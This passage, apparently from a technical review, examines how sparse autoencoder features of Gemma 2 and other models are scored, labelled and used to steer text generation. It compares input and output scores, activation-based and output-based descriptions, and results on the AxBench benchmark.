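$$\frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{r}{|V|} = \frac{1}{|V|} \approx 0.000004$$

The unsteered term is also close to zero when the prompt is neutral, and the researchers note that one can omit it and run the model only once. In practice, the output score is the probability that the steered model assigns to the most likely of 20 tokens.

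The score counts only the most likely of the 20 tokens. A feature that raised each of them to a probability of 0.05 would score only 0.05, even though the model would then always write one of the 20. A feature that raised one token to 0.1 and left the other 19 unchanged would score higher, at 0.1. A score above 0.9 means that the feature makes the model almost certain to write one particular token.

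The score is also measured at only one steering factor, 10, which is high. In the researchers' examples of successful steering, the best factors were 1.6, 4 and 6. At 10, the text has probably already broken down for many features. A high output score therefore shows that a feature can strongly promote its tokens, but not that a lower factor would produce text that is both on topic and readable. The steering experiment has to test that separately.

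### Which layers score high

In the first half of both models, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In roughly the last third, this pattern is reversed. Both scores are low in the layers between. The researchers take this as evidence that early and late layers have different roles, and they suggest that features in the middle may have intermediate ones.

They point out that many early features have coherent lists of top tokens, in answer to the possible objection that the logit lens often gives meaningless results in early layers. A feature in layer 0 has "IN", "inb" and "inning" among its top tokens and is most active on the letters "in" inside words such as "elastin" and "fibrillin", which gives it an input score of 0.889. A layer 1 feature for the Greek letter delta scores 0.867.

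These lists are clearly not random, but a coherent list may still reveal little about what the feature makes the model write. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Input to Output* that the logit lens in shallow layers often just restates the tokens that activated the feature. That would be unsurprising in Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them at the end. In the first layers, the residual stream is still close to the current token's vector, so a decoder vector that represents "the current token is *delta*" will have "delta" at the top of its list, whatever word the model predicts next.

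The low scores in the middle are harder to interpret, because both scores depend on the list $L$. If the list is uninformative, it will match neither the activating tokens nor the promoted ones, and both scores will be low even for a feature with a clear effect. Liu's team have some evidence that this happens. They amplified features of Gemma 2 2B in texts where the features were already active, and had an AI agent describe which tokens gained. They scored each description by the share of the total gain it covered, minus a penalty if it also covered tokens that lost. The average score for 20 sampled features per layer was 0.64 in layer 0, 0.62 in layer 12 and 0.73 in layer 24.

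By this measure, the effects of mid-model features on the output can be described almost as well as those of features near the end. The measure doesn't account for the size of the effect, and the agent could revise its descriptions until they fitted, so early and middle features may still be weaker. But a near-zero output score in Arad's sense shows only that a feature doesn't promote the tokens on its own list, and the feature may still affect the output in other ways.

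### "Primary" and "hair"

To illustrate the two kinds of feature, Arad and colleagues steered one of each in Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "She saw a".

| | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Low strength | A woman in the distance, dressed in black | The same text |
| Medium strength | A teacher responsible for teaching her son | A girl in the crowd whose hair is a mess |
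| High strength | "school" over and over, with an occasional "education" or "primary" | "hair" over and over |

The hair feature can steer the model. At the best strength, the model continued with "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess, but her hair was hers", which is oddly phrased but still a sentence about hair. The feature's input score of 0 means that it was not most active on any of its own 20 tokens. It may be most active on words that come before "hair", as Anthropic's "say X" features are.

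At high strength, the "primary" feature changed the output to what the researchers describe as the text the model would write if the previous word had been "primary", rather than pushing the output towards "primary" itself. This fits the feature's place in layer 8, where the model is still processing its input and 17 layers remain to predict what comes next. Adding the feature at the last position has much the same effect on those layers as if the last word were "primary", and the most natural continuation is "school".

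The researchers mark the "primary" feature as having no steering effect at medium strength because the text contains no spelling of "primary". Yet that text is about a teacher, while the text at low strength is about a woman in black. One sentence may be a coincidence, but someone who had chosen this feature to make the model write about primary education would have been happy with the result.

The two features differ in depth as well as type, with one from an early layer and the other from near the end. Other examples in the paper's appendix are closer in depth. Two features from layer 19 have high output scores and produced natural sentences, one about a profile picture and one in which a man says that if he commits murder, "the crime will be on my conscience". Features for "engineers", "machines" and "exposure", from layers 11, 13 and 16, have high input scores and output scores of 0,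 and the texts shown for them don't mention those topics.

The researchers give 0.2, the lowest factor they tried, as the best for all three. If a feature never produces a token from its list, no factor scores better than another, so 0.2 may just be where the search began. The examples therefore show that these features don't produce their listed tokens, but not what the features do at a factor large enough to have an effect.

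### Whether the output score predicts steering

In the main experiment the researchers steered with every sampled feature on 50 short openings, such as "She saw a" and "The legend goes that". They tried 12 steering factors from 0.2 to 20 and let the model write 20 tokens each time. Their measure of success is the average number of tokens from $L$ in a text, where $S$ is the set of generated texts:

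$$\text{Generation success} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} |\{t \in s : t \in L\}|$$

They also measured perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where Gemma 2 9B supplied the probabilities. For each feature they discarded every steering factor with a generation success above 3, because early trials suggested that the text loses coherence beyond that point. From the rest they chose the factor with the highest ratio of generation success to perplexity.

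Without filtering, mean generation success was about 0.5 to 0.6 in both models, or roughly one listed token in every two texts. The researchers then removed features with output scores below a threshold, which they raised step by step. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and increased the mean by around 0.4. At a threshold of 0.9, the mean reached 1.1 to 1.4, or slightly more than one listed token per text.

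High output scores are concentrated in later layers, so the filter might only be selecting for depth. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only layers 16 to 25 of the 2B model and layers 24 to 41 of the 9B model. Mean generation success was about 0.8 before filtering and, as before, 1.1 to 1.4 for the features with the highest output scores. Restricting the analysis to later layers thus accounts for roughly a third of the total improvement, and filtering by output score accounts for the rest. The control is loose because it still covers 10 layers of the 2B model and 18 of the 9B model, and features may keep improving with depth within those ranges.

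### Features that score high on both

Most features in the sample score high on one measure and near zero on the other. A few score high on both. The researchers' examples from Gemma 2 2B contradict the expectation that if a feature both responds to a word and promotes it, its activation-based label will be correct and steering with it will work.

| Layer | Top logit-lens token | Input score | Output score | Word that appears when steering |
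|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | have | 0.911 | 0.126 | been |
| 13 | entered | 0.778 | 0.387 | into |
| 17 | long | 0.867 | 0.354 | term |
| 18 | contact | 0.867 | 0.215 | lenses |
| 20 | missions | 0.867 | 0.299 | statement |

With the "contact" feature amplified, the model wrote a sentence that repeated "the lenses". It produced a word that often follows "contact", just as it produced "school" with the "primary" feature. The two features seem to differ in which words are among their 20 logit-lens tokens. "Lenses" is among the 20 for "contact", so it counts as a success in the output score, whereas "school" is apparently not among the 20 for "primary", so that feature's output score is close to zero. A hybrid feature may therefore be an ordinary input feature whose 20 tokens include some of the words that often appear next to the feature's word.

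To test whether this pattern holds beyond a few examples, the researchers used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

In a made-up example, "contact" makes up one word in 10,000 and "lenses" one in 100,000. By chance, "contact lenses" would occur once in a billion word pairs. If it occurs once in a million, it is a thousand times more common than expected by chance, and its PMI is about 10 using base-2 logarithms. A PMI of zero means the words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance.

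The researchers calculated the PMI between the tokens a feature generated and its top logit-lens token. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 had clearly higher PMI than the others, whether or not their output scores were high. Features with high output scores and low input scores had negative PMI on average. They explain that such a feature usually generates its top token itself, and the same word rarely occurs twice in a row in ordinary text. They conclude that hybrid features may be less suitable for steering, despite their output scores.

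The test relied on existing PMI values for a collection of web text, and these were available for only 100 to 200 token pairs per model. A negative value also can't distinguish good steering from bad, because the model generates the feature's top token both when it writes a sensible sentence about hair and when it writes "hair" twenty times.

### Circularity in the test

The output score and generation success both depend on the tokens in $L$, the first after one steered step and the second over 20, so some of the correlation between them comes from how they are defined. The prompt used to compute the output score is also one of the 50 openings in the steering experiment.

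The experiment still shows that a test with one prompt and one token usually predicts what happens in longer texts with other prompts and, often, weaker steering. This is not a tautology, because a feature could produce its token at a factor of 10 but have no usable setting below that, or it could work after "In my experience," but fail after other openings. The finding is useful for someone who wants a model to use certain words.

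Generation success depends on a feature's listed tokens, so it doesn't show that features with high output scores are better at producing a concept. It counts "teacher" as a failure for the "primary" feature and "lenses" as a success for the "contact" feature. The measure is fairest to features with high input scores, because their listed tokens are the ones that activate them, and someone who chose such a feature from its activating texts would expect those words. It is least fair to a perceptual feature with an uninformative list, which can bring the right subject into a text without using any listed token. The paper also reports how generation success changes as the output-score threshold rises, but it has no matching analysis for input scores. Its conclusion that input features steer poorly is based on the examples and on the finding that few features score high on both.

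As a baseline, the researchers drew ten random sets of features for each filtered set size and found no significant improvement. This rules out the possibility that any smaller set would have done as well. But a random subset has the same average as the full sample apart from noise, so the baseline was bound to show little improvement. It can't show whether output features have a real advantage or the two measures overlap.

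Perplexity can miss incoherent text, because repetitive text is easy to predict. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of steering as a way to watermark text, a model steered towards formal language endlessly wrote variations on "singular and singularly singular", yet the text's perplexity was only 1.15 times that of unsteered text. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) also reports that the perplexity of steered text did not match its coherence, and suggests that repetition is a reason.

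When a text loops on a listed token, its generation success rises and its perplexity can fall, which would raise the ratio that Arad's group maximise. The cap of 3 keeps most loops out, but it applies to an average over 50 texts. A feature that produced a listed token 20 times in each of seven texts and never in the other 43 would pass with an average of 2.8. The researchers use perplexity only to choose the strength and report generation success alone in their main results, which therefore don't show directly that features with high output scores produce more fluent text.

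Liu and colleagues applied the same ratio to their own Gemma 2 2B texts, which a judge model rated for quality. Texts at the strengths chosen by the ratio had a mean rating of 0.105, compared with 0.140 at strengths chosen by the judge's ratings on separate prompts. Part of that gap is inevitable, since the second method chooses strengths by the same kind of rating used in the comparison. Repetition dominated the texts at factors of 3 and above.

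### A test with a judge and a fixed layer

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, keeping the layer constant and measuring success without using the list. They trained 30 SAEs on one middle layer of each of three models, and steered with 100 features from every SAE. A judge model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a text that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall, which removes the advantage of text stuck in a loop.

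| Features used | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Qwen 2.5 3B, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.171 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.255 | 0.292 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.289 | 0.399 |

Selecting by output score raised the ratings by 71% to 80%. Layer depth can't explain the increase, because all the features for a given model came from the same layer. Overlap between the two token counts can't explain it either, because the judge didn't count listed tokens. Arad's group reports gains on AxBench, a steering benchmark that uses the same kind of ratings.

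"Token confidence", in the last row of the table, did better than the output score in every model, and it doesn't use the logit lens. Wang's team amplified each feature and measured the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. They preferred the features that changed this average the most, in either direction, no matter which tokens gained. Many features hardly affect the next token, and any method that removes them will improve average steering performance. A good part of the output score's success may therefore come from removing these features rather than from finding ones that promote the right words.

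The comparison between the two methods is not entirely even. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues ranked the features by confidence change, tried several subsets and kept the one that steered best. They then used a subset of the same size for the output score. Choosing the subset by how well it steered probably inflated the figures in the last row, and perhaps those in the row above it.

The judged results also disagree. Liu and colleagues saw no gain from filtering features by output score in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, where a high output score was a less reliable sign of fluent text that followed the instruction. Their steering strengths, instructions and judge differed from those of Arad's group, and they consider their result compatible with a real gain in the 9B model.

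Arad and colleagues list some limits of their study. They studied only features of the residual stream, not those of the attention or feed-forward parts of a layer. They used only Gemma 2 and the Gemma Scope SAEs, a limit that Wang's results for Qwen and for five types of SAE partly address. They also steered with one feature at a time, although several features together might have stronger or more complex effects.

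## Describing a feature by what activates it or by what it promotes

Arad's group compared features with each other, but a person who wants to steer a model usually has to guess what each feature will do from its label alone. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested how reliable such labels are. They wrote several descriptions of each feature, some based on the texts that activate it and others on the tokens it promotes, and checked which ones matched what the feature does.

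### MaxAct, VocabProj and TokenChange

All three methods give a language model (GPT-4o mini) data about a feature and have it write a short description. They differ only in which data they give the model.

The usual activation-based labels come from MaxAct, short for maximally activating examples, which shows an explainer the sentences that activated the feature most, typically five. For SAE features, the researchers took existing MaxAct labels from Neuronpedia. They also regenerated the labels for 1,080 features, and the new labels did about as well as the originals.

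VocabProj (vocabulary projection) adds an explainer to the logit lens. The explainer is given the 50 tokens that the decoder vector promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most. The team also tried using the encoder vector instead, since the encoder determines when a feature is active. On small samples, descriptions based on the decoder's tokens predicted what activates the feature at least as well as those based on the encoder's, though the margins of error were wide.

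For TokenChange, the researchers run the model on 32 random snippets of 32 tokens each, first normally and then with the feature clamped to a high value. They average the change in each token's logit over all $N = 1{,}024$ positions:

$$\Delta(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\text{logit}_j^{\text{clamped}}(w) - \text{logit}_j^{\text{normal}}(w)\right]$$

The explainer then sees the 20 tokens that gained most and the 20 that lost most.

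Only TokenChange is causal, because it changes the feature and measures what happens. MaxAct only records when the feature is active. The researchers call VocabProj "correlative", though it does calculate the feature's effect along the direct path to the output. TokenChange also captures what later layers do with the feature, so in principle it could reveal that the "primary" feature from layer 8 promotes "school", which apparently isn't among the feature's logit-lens tokens.

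VocabProj also needs by far the least compute, since it takes one matrix multiplication. TokenChange needs little compute for a single feature but requires a separate run for each one, while MaxAct gets the activations of every feature from a single pass over a dataset. Neuronpedia's 25,000 passages of 128 tokens come to 3.2 million tokens, and TokenChange processes that many after about 3,100 features. The paper estimates that describing all the feed-forward features of Gemma 2 2B takes hundreds of times less compute with TokenChange than with MaxAct, which is hard to reconcile with one run per feature.

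### The "trade war" feature

One feature in the paper activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the concept of war in the output. Both facts are needed to explain the feature, which makes the model more likely to write "war" in a business or social setting, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

Someone who read only the sentences that activate this feature would label it "business competition" and would probably be surprised that amplifying it produces text about war. The feature is perceptual for business competition and motor for war, so it can be classified as one or the other only with respect to a particular concept.

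A blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes another such feature, from layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. The words that activate it most include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and the tokens it promotes include "week", "day" and "year". It seems to help the model write phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day". Its MaxAct label is "References to political events and milestones", which doesn't mention time.

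### Testing a description against the input and the output

The input test measures whether a description predicts what activates the feature. A language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The researchers record the feature's highest activation in each sentence and average over each group. The description passes if

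$$\bar{m}_{\text{activating}} > \bar{m}_{\text{neutral}}$$

If an SAE feature is inactive in all ten sentences, both averages are zero and the description fails. A useless description of a rarely active feature will therefore fail almost every time. Neurons are seldom exactly zero, so a useless description of a neuron would pass about half the time. The input scores of neurons and SAE features are therefore not comparable.

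The output test measures whether a description matches the text that the steered model writes. The model continues each of three openings, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens, with the feature clamped at each of four values, two positive and two negative. This gives 12 texts. Steering with two random features gives two more sets of 12. A judge model reads the description and all three sets and has to pick the set that belongs to the feature, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

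Because features need different steering strengths, the team set the strength separately for each one, so that the next-token distribution moved a fixed distance from the unsteered one (a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5). When they doubled both distances for 800 features, the results were similar, but some texts broke down into one repeated word.

The texts are strange even at the chosen strengths. For a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", the model wrote about an epidemic of flies in restaurants and an invasion of worms in a barn. Negative clamping produced texts about unrelated things such as films and prices. Half of the texts given to the judge may therefore be of little use, so even a perfect description might score below 100%.

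### What each kind of description predicts

The researchers sampled 40 features per layer from every SAE and 80 neurons per layer from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The next table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the output test, with margins of error of about 2 to 3 points. In the last column, each description is the other three joined together.

| Output test (chance: 33.3) | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three joined |
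|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.2 |

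Because a guessing judge would score 33.3, the differences are larger than they look. Suppose the judge recognises the right set for a share $q$ of the features and guesses for the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$q + \frac{1-q}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{3 \times \text{accuracy} - 1}{2}$$

For the residual-stream features of Gemma 2, this gives 24% for MaxAct, 35% for VocabProj, 32% for TokenChange and 50% for the joined description. On this simple model, MaxAct, the usual kind of label, helped the judge for about a quarter of the features, and adding the output side roughly doubled that share. For Gemma's feed-forward features, MaxAct's share is only 3%, though those features may be hard to describe by any method. Gur-Arieh's team suggest that they change the residual stream only gradually, which makes them harder to steer with.

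Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the output-based methods beat MaxAct on this test for all models and feature types, but their figures show exceptions. TokenChange is ahead in six of the seven rows, and clearly ahead in both Gemma rows and for the Llama neurons. VocabProj is ahead in four rows and clearly behind for Llama's residual stream, where MaxAct does almost as well as any other method. VocabProj also does worse in early layers, as expected, because it skips the layers in between. Output-based labels therefore have an advantage in Gemma 2, the model that Arad's group studied, but this advantage does not always hold elsewhere.

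MaxAct does better than both output-based methods on the input test in every row. The last column shows the results when the explainer received the data from all three methods at once and wrote a single description.

| Input test | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | One description from all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 |
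| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 86.2 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 |

Combined descriptions do best on both tests, with few exceptions. For the Llama neurons, VocabProj alone is slightly ahead on the output test, and a more elaborate version of MaxAct, which writes several labels and keeps the one that best predicts activations, is ahead on the input test at 89.8. Tokens help predict the output, as expected, but more surprisingly, they also improve predictions of what activates the feature, by 10 points for Gemma's residual stream. The researchers suggest that a longer description makes it more likely that at least one word in the test sentences activates the feature,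 so the gain may come partly from length.

The output test probably favours token-based descriptions somewhat. The judge's instructions tell it to look for the description's literal words as well as its themes, and descriptions based on token lists are likely to contain the words that the steered model repeats. As a check, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features without this judge. They also preferred MaxAct for the input side, VocabProj for the output side and the combined description for both, although VocabProj did slightly worse on the output side than the team expected.

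All the scores in a row come from the same features, steered in the same way, so the difference between VocabProj's 56.5 and MaxAct's 49.2 must come from the descriptions. The experiment shows that activation-based labels can mislead a person who is steering. It doesn't show that perceptual features are weaker than motor features, because the researchers didn't sort features into those two groups or compare how well each group steers.

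Misleading labels could still make perceptual features seem weak. Someone who amplifies the "business competition" feature and gets text about war may conclude that the feature steers badly, when it steers well towards a concept its label omits. Selecting features by Arad's output score keeps those whose effect matches their listed tokens. This would avoid the mistake whether or not the rejected features had strong effects of their own.

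### How often the two descriptions agree

The researchers also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand. They sorted the pairs into four groups.

| Relation | Share | MaxAct description (shortened) | VocabProj description (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | Storytelling genres, especially horror and suspense |
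| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching and the study of birds |
| Different | 13% | Notable locations, organizations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalization |

"Composition" means the descriptions cover different parts of one function, as with "trade war". "Abstraction" means the promoted tokens represent a broader concept than the activating texts do. Someone who wanted to steer towards birds could have found the bird feature from either description. On that reading, the activation-based label names roughly the right subject in 64% of cases and a different one in the other 36%.

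The true share of misleading labels may be higher, because the researchers considered descriptions that had passed both the input and output tests. Those tests would remove many labels that fail to predict what a feature does.

### Features with no activating text

MaxAct cannot describe a feature that no text in the dataset activates. Researchers call such features "dead", and they make up as much as 29% of some Gemma 2 SAEs. Dead features have decoder vectors too, so VocabProj and TokenChange still work on them.

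The team tried to activate 1,850 features that Neuronpedia's data classed as dead. For each feature, they had Gemini write 150 sentences based on its output-side descriptions, and they made another 1,450 prompts by randomly combining its tokens. Of the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9% of the feed-forward ones. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was only the beginning-of-text marker and one token.

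A single word with no context is very unlike ordinary text, so these results show that the features can be active, but not that the model normally uses them. The paper also doesn't report how many features would have activated on the same number of prompts made from unrelated tokens.

One of the revived features, from layer 23, is more relevant to steering. Its VocabProj description is about gaming, players and game mechanics, and amplifying it made the model write about unbalanced games, a FIFA title and a night of bowling. Someone choosing features by their activation-based labels could not have found this one, because it had no such label.

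### Other tests of activation-based labels

Earlier work at Anthropic had already raised doubts about these labels. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and co-authors tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. They had picked the features by the contexts that activate them. They measured how steering changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, using factors between −5 and 5 because its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell sharply outside that range.

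Some labels predicted the effect well. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature labelled as about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A "gender bias awareness" feature, which activates on discussions of gender bias, increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A label like this gives the feature's topic but not the direction of its effect, so a user could easily have amplified this feature hoping to reduce bias.

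Anthropic's team concluded that there is a "disconnect between feature activation context and resulting behavior", but some of the side effects they saw may have another cause. In a preliminary comparison, changing the prompt had side effects similar to those of steering, even though prompting doesn't use a decoder vector. Opinions on abortion and immigration often go together in training text, so any method that shifts one may also shift the other. The team also had no output-side labels for these features, so it is unknown whether such labels would have predicted the side effects.

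Also in 2024, Paulo and others compared ordinary label scores with intervention scoring, which evaluates a label by the effect of changing the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that several of the ordinary scores correlated negatively with intervention scores. If that held generally, keeping only the features with the best activation-based labels would make the selection slightly worse for steering.

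A recent experiment found a positive correlation, though a very weak one. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with and without a penalty on large weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2\right)$$

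They kept every decoder vector at length 1, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder. They sampled 300 features from each SAE, labelled them by what activated them, and steered each labelled feature on three prompts. GPT-5.1 judged whether the steered text was more closely related to the label than the unsteered text.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a valid label | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
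| Successful steering | 57 of 900 texts (6.3%) | 72 of 555 texts (13.0%) |
| Correlation of label score with success | 0.060 | 0.144 |

The label score measures how well another model can predict a feature's activations from its label. Without the penalty, the correlation between this score and steering success was very weak and not statistically significant. With the penalty, it was significant but still small. Labels scored about equally well in both SAEs, so the match between a feature's label and its effect improved, not the labels.

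Both success rates are low, but the labels may not have caused most of the failures. Jedryszek and Crook steered every feature at the same strength, which may explain some of the failures. They also didn't label the features by output, so a failure could mean that the feature promoted something else or that it had no visible effect.

The doubling is less impressive than it sounds because it excludes the 115 features in the penalised SAE that had no valid label. If those features had been steered and all failed, the success rate would have been 72 of 900, or 8.0%. The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the SAE's features. The authors suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller set, but they did not test this by training a smaller SAE without the penalty.

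## The AxBench steering benchmark and its re-runs

A misleading label does the most harm when someone starts with a concept and has to find a feature for it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this situation. It measures how well a method detects a concept in text and how well it makes a model write about it. SAE features did badly in its comparison with prompting, fine-tuning and vectors trained on examples. Arad and colleagues blame this partly on the choice of features, and report that filtering by output score closes most of the gap. But Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later achieved a similar improvement with features chosen mainly by what activates them.

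### How AxBench scores a steered text

Wu's team took their concepts from Neuronpedia's activation-based labels for Gemma Scope features, so each concept is the label of an SAE feature. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four settings, which were two layers in each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models. The trained methods use 144 examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini generated half of them with the concept included, and Gemma generated the other half as ordinary answers.

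To test steering, the researchers drew ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of everyday requests, and let the steered model write up to 128 tokens at each of 14 strengths. GPT-4o-mini then gave every text the three ratings from 0 to 2 that Wang's team later adopted, for concept ($C$), instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

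$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}} = \frac{3\,C I F}{CI + CF + IF}$$

The researchers chose the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

Two examples from Jørgensen and Hansen, who use the same ratings, show what the harmonic mean does. When they amplified an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. When they amplified a "China" feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing.

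| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alcohol" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 12/8 = 1.5 |
| "China" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0/2 = 0 |

A single zero makes the product $CIF$ zero, so the guide to Beijing gets no credit for its concept and fluency ratings.

Since the ratings are whole numbers, a text without a zero scores at least 1. SAE features averaged 0.19 at layer 20 of the 9B model, so at least 80% of the texts had a zero on at least one rating. These zeros are hard to avoid by adjusting the steering strength. For every method, Wu and colleagues found that relevance to the instruction fell steadily as the strength rose, while the concept rating mostly rose at first and then dropped again in the earlier layers.

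### The best detectors were not the best at steering

For detection, each method scored every test text, and Wu's team measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows both tests for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Detection, layer 20 | Detection, layer 31 | Steering, layer 20 | Steering, layer 31 |
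|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.940 | 0.943 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | | | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | | | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

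The prompting method uses a prompt, written by GPT-4o-mini, that tells the model to include the concept. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune the model by training a small number of extra parameters, which change the model's weights in LoRA and its activations in LoReFT. The difference-in-means vector is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A linear probe is a vector trained only to tell the two groups of texts apart.

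Over all four settings, difference-in-means, the probe and ReFT-r1 were the best detectors, with average scores of 0.938 to 0.942 and no significant difference between them. Their average steering scores were very different, at 0.543 for ReFT-r1, 0.239 for difference-in-means and 0.098 for the probe. The probe steered worse than the SAE features.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. The vector's dot product with the activations measures how strongly the concept is present, and during training this determines how much of the vector is added. The vector is trained to make example texts containing the concept more likely, so in this report's terms it is trained to be both perceptual and motor. ReFT-r1 was the only vector method that came near fine-tuning at steering.

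The two SAE rows are more relevant to choosing a feature. The features with the right labels were generally poor detectors of what those labels described, only somewhat better than guessing at layer 20, so their weak steering isn't evidence against perceptual features in general. To give SAEs the same advantage as the trained methods, the researchers also searched each SAE for the feature that best separated the training texts. This raised average detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, which slipped from an average of 0.165 to 0.157.

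The detection scores may overstate how well the trained methods and the searched features detect concepts, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote many of those without it, so a detector could have learned to recognise the writer as well as the concept. Any features the search picked for GPT-4o-mini's style would have been bad choices for steering towards the concept. Wu and colleagues also warn that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the low SAE scores.

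The scores above come from adding the decoder vector. Clamping the labelled features instead, as Anthropic's researchers do, lowered the average from 0.165 to 0.088. The drop was smaller in the 9B model, from 0.140 to 0.120 at layer 31.

### Arad's re-run with the output score

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on the 9B model with the same 1,000 concept-feature pairs, 500 per layer. They then removed features whose output score (the probability the model assigns to one of the feature's own listed tokens when the feature is amplified) fell below a threshold.

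| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Wu's result, all features | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The paper's abstract advertises an improvement of two to three times. The strictest filter does give 2.9 times Wu's score at layer 20 and 3.4 times at layer 31. But the re-run already scored higher than Wu's before any filtering. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the gains are

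$$\frac{0.546}{0.293} \approx 1.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.470}{0.387} \approx 1.2$$

At layer 31, three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 came from re-running the experiment and only one quarter from the filter.

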